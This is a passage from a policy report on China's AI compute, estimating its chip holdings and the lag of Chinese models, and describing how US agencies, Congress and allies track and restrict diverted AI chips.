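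A developer that rented a large cluster abroad, or took a bigger share of the chips at home, could do much better. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that AI progress depends on how much compute a single project controls. It estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. China could therefore catch up with or even overtake American developers by concentrating its chips in one project. This would not change the national total, so analysts need to track both the number of chips and how they are divided among companies.

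### How far compute explains the gap between models

Many American analysts believe that a shortage of chips limits what Chinese developers can achieve. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites public complaints by leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek about limited access to compute. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reaches a similar conclusion after talks with several Chinese AI companies, and cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry.

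Export controls only partly explain the shortage. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Kyle Chan also pointed to limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

By contrast, Jensen Huang argued on a podcast that China already has enough compute to build frontier AI, and asked why it could not use four or ten times as many chips, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. Huang has a commercial interest in selling to China, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) keeps Huawei from making ten times as many chips. But Chinese developers have done better than their chip supply would suggest.

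The recent evidence on that comes mostly from Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In September, a Mozilla report put these models about four months behind the leading American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On 23 October, the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on an index of model ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

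That three-point lead had grown by 4 December, when Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the firm's Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the gap at 93 days, counted from when American models first reached the same level. The best American open model was 177 days behind. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warns that the Chinese lag could reach nine months.

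A simple calculation shows how much of this gap chips could explain. If models improved only with training compute, and the compute used at the frontier grew fivefold a year, then

lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(5)

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, which would put China 14 or 15 months behind. Counting rented chips as Chinese reduces the ratio to about five and the implied lag to a year. The observed lag is three to nine months, which corresponds to a ratio of only 1.5 to 3.3. National chip totals therefore overstate China's disadvantage in making good models.

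One reason is that American compute is divided among several rival companies and many other uses, as the AI Futures Project points out. Chinese developers may also use their chips more efficiently. Moonshot attributes the gains of its earlier model, Kimi K3, to changes in the model's design.

A third possible reason is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, argues that K3.1 Pro disproves the claim that Chinese models owe everything to distillation, because Moonshot improved it after American companies had strengthened their defences. The release is evidence against the extreme version of that claim, but Moonshot could have collected outputs before the defences went up, or found ways around them, so a single release cannot show how much distillation contributed. If the lag grew over the next few releases while the defences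 held, that would suggest distillation had mattered a great deal.

Benchmarks add further uncertainty. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of tests to measure the gap over several years, because each test reflects what was hard when it was designed. They still found that Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic so successful. Public tests also miss any stronger models that companies keep for internal use.

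Compute has more effect on how many people a developer can serve and how many experiments it can run. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Lower prices and weaker demand may explain some of the gap, but the high prices for H200s and the huge order for weaker cards suggest that Chinese companies would sell more AI services if they had more chips.

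Even for serving users, the limit applies only to compute that Chinese companies must supply themselves. Anyone can run an open Chinese model on their own hardware, and Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services are helping these models spread. A count of China's chips would therefore greatly underestimate how widely people use Chinese AI.

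In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that China would probably match American models that year but the United States would keep its advantage in total compute. The compute prediction has held up better. The American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, while the best American models still lead by some months.

For a security assessment, the chip total is most useful as an upper limit on what China could train and serve. Analysts should test China's models to judge how good they are.

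### What the chips are for

Most of China's chips belong to companies that run chatbots, shops and video apps, and a chip count cannot show whether the armed forces also use those chips. Chan testified that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for defence and attack, which is evidence of intent but not of how many chips they have. The purchases by military-linked universities prove some demand, on a scale of dozens of chips.

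ChinaTalk estimates that surveillance, military-related and industrial uses together account for 45,000 H100e of demand, the figure in which it has the least confidence. Even a precise number would be a poor measure of the danger, because although training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, the armed forces could run a finished model on a few servers, and they could download an open one for free. A shortage of chips is therefore a weak reason to expect little military use.

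Beijing's intent is also hard to infer from the chips in Hong Kong. Its refusal to let them into the mainland could reflect confidence in Huawei or fear of depending on Washington. The refusal does not show that China has all the compute it needs, because Chinese companies are clearly trying to buy more.

### Stating the result

With likelihood and confidence kept separate, an assessment for December 2026 might look like this.

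| Judgement | Likelihood | Confidence in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| China had 1.5 to 3 million H100e on its territory at the end of 2025 | About 90% | Moderate, because the smuggling estimate is weak |
| A Chinese developer could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's | Very likely | High, because one known site has enough chips |
| A Chinese developer could match the largest American run | Unlikely | Low, because companies do not publish their training compute |
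| The best public Chinese model is three to nine months behind | Likely | Moderate, because tests disagree |
| The armed forces use a large share of China's compute | Unknown | Very low |

An assessment should not give numbers more exactly than the evidence supports. ChinaTalk lists 197,789 A100s among China's legal imports but considers this one of its least certain legal-import figures, so "about 200,000" would better reflect that uncertainty. CNAS (2025) handled this well by giving its estimate of smuggling in 2024 as a wide range of round numbers and describing it as an extrapolation from known cases.

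CNAS also estimated that smuggled chips made up 1 to 40% of the training capacity that China acquired that year, with a median of 10%, and 1 to 30% of the inference capacity, with a median of 6%. These ranges are so wide that a policy which makes sense only at the median would be risky.

Some comparisons can be reliable even when the estimates have wide ranges. Epoch AI points out that estimates for two owners can share the same source of error. If Nvidia sold 10% more chips than analysts think, for example, the totals for Google and Microsoft would probably both be too low, and their order might not change. The American lead over China is more certain, because even the top of China's range, 4.3 million H100e, is less than the roughly 5 million that Google alone owned at the end of 2025.

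The assessment should also list near-term events that would change it. If Beijing let the H200s in from Hong Kong, China would gain 600,000 H100e. If all data centres abroad cut off their Chinese tenants by the 17 February 2027 deadline, China could lose access to about 1 million H100e, a third of what it could use at the end of 2025.

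## Who does the tracking, and under what law

No American agency could write that assessment from its own files. BIS has the export licences, prosecutors have suspects' messages, intelligence agencies may have seen servers arrive in China, and Nvidia has the serial numbers. Each collected its records for a different purpose, and law and habit keep many of those records separate.

### Who holds which records

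| Holder | Records | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | Licence applications, export filings, inspection reports | Resales between foreign companies |
| Customs and Border Protection | Export filings, cargo searches | Shipments that never touch an American port |
| FBI, other federal investigators and the Justice Department | Seized phones, bank records, witnesses | Deals that nobody has reported |
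| CIA, NSA and NGA (the satellite-imagery agency) | Intercepted messages, informants, images | Which buyers and licences BIS is unsure about |
| Treasury | Suspicious payments | What the money bought |
| Chip designers and server makers | Serial numbers, first buyers, repair requests | Later owners |

Agencies share export filings fairly well. BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can all read them, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Intelligence reaches BIS less reliably. Christian Chung, a former US intelligence officer writing in Lawfare in 2025, describes one-off reports that arrive by email, phone call or briefing book, often after a violation. BIS has a unit that reviews secret and open information about foreign buyers, but it is small. A joint centre for export enforcement mostly keeps the agencies' cases from interfering with one another.

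In criminal cases, grand jury secrecy also limits what prosecutors can share with licensing officers, so a BIS official could review an application from a company whose emails the Justice Department has already read.

Companies and the government also withhold information from each other. Nvidia says BIS never formally warned it about Megaspeed, and BIS has to ask for most company records. The agency could get records of the next layer of sales from a handful of big distributors. Avellar and Grunewald name Arrow Electronics, Ingram Micro and TD Synnex. But the resellers who buy from them are small, numerous and spread around the world.

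### Staff and money

BIS had 585 funded positions in 2024, up from 403 in 2013, according to Congress's audit office, GAO. Its funding roughly doubled over those years. But BIS used the latest increases mainly for controls on Russia and for a new office that protects communications technology, so chip tracking gained less than the totals suggest. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and assessed its staffing needs one budget at a time.

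For the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, the administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for BIS, which had received $235 million the year before. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request FY2027* puts the share for export enforcement at about $255 million. The number of inspectors posted abroad would rise from 25 to more than 65, according to *More Guards, No Guides*, a note by the law firm Sheppard Mullin. There were 12 in June 2025, when Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* reported a plan for 30. These inspectors check machine tools, aircraft parts and many other goods as well as chips.

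Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department wanted nearly $152 million for 290 new agents and 23 support specialists, or about $485,000 per position. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate for a chip-tracking bill, assumes that a BIS employee's compensation is $240,000 a year. Much of the difference would presumably pay for offices, travel and equipment.

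The House Appropriations Committee's spending bill includes the full $450 million, according to the committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*. The committee approved the bill on 13 May 2026 by 32 votes to 28, along party lines, according to Bloomberg Tax's *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill* (2026). Committee approval does not provide any money, because both chambers have to agree on the final sum. That sum may be lower than the request, as it was the previous year, when the administration asked for $303 million and Congress enacted $235 million.

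Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the House that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines. Past results give this some support. BIS's enforcement arm cost $87 million in fiscal year 2025 and generated $192 million in penalties, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. But tripling the budget would probably not triple the fines, since one large settlement can make up most of a year's total. Fines are also a poor measure of success in tracking chips, because an agent who stops a shipment before it leaves may bring in no money.

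The maximum civil fine is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the sale. David Peters, the head of the enforcement arm, considers this too low to deter anyone. For AI servers, the size of the maximum fine may matter less than whether the government can collect it. Twice the value of a $300,000 server is $600,000, but a shell company in Hong Kong can close before it pays.

### Intelligence analysts at BIS

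The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for BIS and the intelligence agencies to work together on enforcing chip controls. Chung found that the plan lacked details and proposed a small first step. About ten analysts and targeting officers, who decide which people and companies to investigate, would move to desks beside BIS's enforcement staff. Agency heads could arrange this by memorandum, without a new law or budget. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence could lend secure rooms and computers, which BIS lacks.

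An analyst at BIS could check a new Malaysian buyer against intercepted messages before the licence decision. At present, such help usually comes only after investigators have opened a case. The analyst would also learn what BIS needs to know. An agency that intercepts talk of servers for Johor may ignore it unless someone has told it which data centre BIS has doubts about.

Chung also recommends that the agencies declassify more warnings for companies and allies, with sources removed. A warning might describe how smugglers name their shell companies. Such warnings could have helped in a case like Megaspeed's, where the government had suspicions but the seller kept shipping.

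Secret evidence is hard to use in court because defendants are entitled to see the evidence against them. A judge can allow an unclassified summary, but an agency may still drop a charge rather than risk exposing an informant. Prosecutors can instead treat a secret tip as a lead and build the case on customs records or a seized phone. BIS can more easily use secret evidence to refuse a licence or put a company on the Entity List, since neither step needs a public trial.

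The agencies have other priorities. The NSA's AI Security Center already competes with the rest of the agency for scarce technical staff. Chung suggests that the White House add export enforcement to the classified list that guides intelligence collection. The Commerce Department both promotes and restricts exports, and Chung blames this conflict for stalling broader blacklists. Better intelligence would help BIS aim its restrictions more narrowly, but the commerce secretary can still overrule a well-informed objection to a sale.

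Collecting information on firms in friendly countries is more delicate. The US government has long prohibited spying to benefit American companies. An agency may try to find out whether a Malaysian cloud company forwards servers to China, but the same files would probably show the company's prices and customers, which would be useful to an American competitor. According to Chung, uncertainty about what the prohibition allows makes agencies slow to assign people to this work. If such spying became public, the United States could also lose the help that Malaysia or Taiwan gives when asked.

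American companies may worry that whatever they tell BIS will reach the intelligence agencies. Chung would keep company reports away from the people who direct intelligence collection and have inspectors general check that the separation holds. This might reassure companies, but it would also cut analysts off from some of the best leads. For example, the doubts Supermicro's compliance staff had about a customer were more useful than most of what a satellite could have shown.

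### Auditors and informants

BIS could do more checks without hiring many inspectors by accrediting private auditors, as IAPS has proposed. Auditors could examine how well an exporter vets its customers and whether the chips are still in place. They would need access to confidential export filings, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS build a secure system for sharing them.

An auditor who depends on the exporter for work has a reason to be lenient. Prosecutors say a Supermicro manager arranged such a "friendly" auditor. BIS could reduce the risk by assigning the auditors itself and rechecking a random sample of their work.

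Informants can reveal plans that an auditor would never see. Large diversions need packers, drivers and clerks, and a reward might tempt any of them to come forward. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would create a BIS reward programme for informants. The Senate passed it unanimously on 20 May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

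If BIS paid rewards for tips out of the fines it collected, as some other American agencies do, the programme would cost little until tips led to fines. It would also attract more tips about companies that can pay large fines, such as server makers, than about brokers with no assets. BIS would need staff to sort the useful tips from the malicious ones.

### A duty to track chips, and the companies' objections

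The Chip Security Act would place the main duty on the companies. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on controlled chips sent abroad. The department could choose location checks, audits or other methods.

The bill's wording allows weak checks. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill mentions "periodic" audits, which owners could prepare for, and does not require random ones. Rehman has no legal training, but the Supermicro case supports the concern, since the defendants allegedly had time to fill a warehouse with replicas. The Commerce Department could fix this by requiring short notice and random selection in its regulations.

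The bill would also require companies that make, sell or transfer AI chips without needing a licence to answer the department's requests for information. This could be as useful as the location checks, because it would cover many of the intermediate sales that BIS cannot see now. But the requirement would be hard to enforce against foreign resellers.

The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need only ten more employees for all of this, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. That estimate looks low. If 45,000 chips a year failed a location check, as in the earlier example, ten people would each have about 18 failures to investigate every working day, in addition to writing the regulations and processing licences. Companies or auditors would therefore have to resolve most failures before they reached BIS.

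This is one reason companies object to the cost. The budget office estimated that answering information requests would cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold at which it flags a burden on business. But it left out what companies must do to get or keep an export licence, because the law does not count such conditions as a mandate. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to the cost of location checks. Most of that cost would probably come from following up failed checks.

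Tracking would also expose companies to more liability, because a chip designer's responsibility for resales depends on what it knew. BIS's guidance already forbids companies to "self-blind" by avoiding information. Once a chip's signal suggests it may be in Shenzhen, the designer can no longer say it had no reason to ask. This is an advantage for the government. Congress could make the liability fairer by protecting companies that promptly report a suspicious signal, so that they aren't worse off for looking for diversion.

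Lost sales are the largest sums at stake. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, and the Dutch toolmaker ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. These figures are relevant to sales bans, but tracking alone doesn't prohibit any sales. It would reduce lawful sales only if buyers distrusted the checks enough to choose another supplier.

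### Where the bills stood on 8 December 2026

Congress had enacted none of the pending chip bills by 8 December. That day a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which contains three chip measures. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House could vote within days. The bill would then need approval from the Senate and the president.

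| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require checks for diverted chips | House committee approved it on 26 March; chip-tracking requirements are in the defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban Blackwell sales to China for 18 months; let Congress block other advanced sales | House committee approved a version; measures are in the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict more chipmaking tools | House committee approved a version; a softened text is in the defence bill |
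| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS require licences for renting chips | House passed it on 12 January; referred to a Senate committee; the defence bill has its own remote-access provision |
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | Reward informants | Senate passed it on 20 May; sent to the House |

The committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0, according to the bill history in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) linked the bill's new urgency to the indictment a week earlier. By July, sponsors expected the three measures to be added to the Senate's defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last important holdout. He gave his approval on 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing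 with Huang.

The defence bill is a promising route because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, but lawmakers can still remove individual measures. In December 2025 they left out the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called this a victory for Nvidia.

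The ban on Blackwell chips would change little at first, since BIS already presumes it will refuse licences for them. Its main effect would be to stop the administration from relaxing that policy for 18 months. For other advanced chips, Congress would get 30 days to block a licence. This review would also give lawmakers regular information about proposed sales, which they have had to demand from the Commerce Department.

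The Remote Access Security Act passed the House 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It would let the Commerce Department control a foreign person's remote access to chips when it finds a serious security risk. BIS's November rule affects Chinese tenants indirectly, by requiring licences for the chips in the data centre. The Act would let BIS regulate the rental itself, which would strengthen its legal position if a cloud company sued.

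### What other governments can do

American export law applies to the chips wherever they go, but American officers cannot arrest people abroad. BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority. For a criminal case, the Justice Department must get the suspect extradited or wait until the suspect travels. The countries along the route can act sooner if their own laws allow it.

Malaysia gave itself that power in July 2025, when its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting American AI chips, or moving them through the country, needs a permit and must give 30 days' notice. Smugglers can still mislabel servers, but doing so is now an offence that Malaysian customs can act on, and officers have since stopped at least two such shipments. Malaysia cannot use the permit rule to find out who rents the chips that stay in the country.

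Singapore has said it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, though it expects companies there to take account of them. Its investigators have therefore relied on fraud law, which requires proof that someone lied to a supplier. Fraud law can punish a false end-user statement, but it does not give Singapore a record of every shipment, as a permit requirement would.

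Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own control list in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply them. This would not stop an order from an unknown front company, like the one suspected of obtaining dies for Huawei, unless someone had already linked that company to Huawei.

The export control lists of many American allies largely follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that decides by consensus and includes Russia. The American limits on AI chips are not on the Wassenaar list. A European customs officer may therefore see a server restricted by the United States leaving and have no local law against it, unless the country has added its own control or the buyer is military. The MATCH Act would give partner countries 150 days to align their rules on chipmaking tools, but that would not solve the problem for finished chips.

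Chung suggests quieter cooperation through standing intelligence exchanges on AI that include the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Some governments that would not risk a public dispute with China will share a smuggler's name in private. These exchanges can help governments find a shipment, but they still need a law to stop it.

China probably has the best count of the chips it imports legally, since companies need Beijing's approval to bring in H200s. Beijing requires approval to protect demand for Chinese chips, and it has no reason to share the records. Officials may also tolerate smuggled chips that they would refuse to approve openly. If Beijing strictly enforced its import restrictions, it would reduce smuggling as a side effect, but outsiders could not easily tell whether fewer chips were arriving or importers had stopped declaring them.

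### Do looser exports make chips harder to track?

During the House debate on remote access in January 2026, Democratic congressman Gabe Amo said President Trump's repeal of the Biden-era worldwide licensing plan had left "no clear or consistent safeguards" against adversaries using American chips remotely. He also complained that the administration had loosened controls on chips for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

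It is fair to criticise the repeal for leaving BIS knowing less about where Chinese companies were renting, because it removed the plan's reporting duty for data centres. The November rule restores some of that information, but only for the data centres and countries it covers.

Supporters of licensed sales can reply that legal chips are much easier to count than smuggled ones. A licensed H200 has an application, a named buyer and an export filing, while a smuggled B200 has false papers or none.

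Both arguments can be right, because loosening controls can either add to the government's records or reduce them. Replacing a ban with licences gives it records of chips that would otherwise have arrived secretly or not at all, but it loses records when it stops requiring licences. Since 2025 the United States has replaced a ban with licences for H200s going to China, and has dropped a plan that would have required licences for sales almost everywhere else.

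The H200 sales have so far been a disappointing demonstration. BIS's approvals are on record, but it has not published a count of the export filings, so the number of chips in Hong Kong is still in doubt. The records also become less useful after delivery, because someone has to compare serial numbers to tell a smuggled H200 from a licensed one, and American inspectors can visit a site in China only with Beijing's consent.

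Legal sales might also replace some smuggling of older chips, but much of the demand for smuggling the newest ones would remain. Smuggled chips sold briskly during the 2025 H20 ban, which suggests that some buyers turn to smugglers when legal supply stops. However, many of those chips were better than the H20, and a buyer who wants a B200 will not be satisfied with a licensed H200.

Licensed sales can make chips easier to track, but the order of events supports the critics. BIS opened the way for H200 licences in January 2026, before the administration had requested the larger inspection force and while Congress was still debating whether to require chip tracking.
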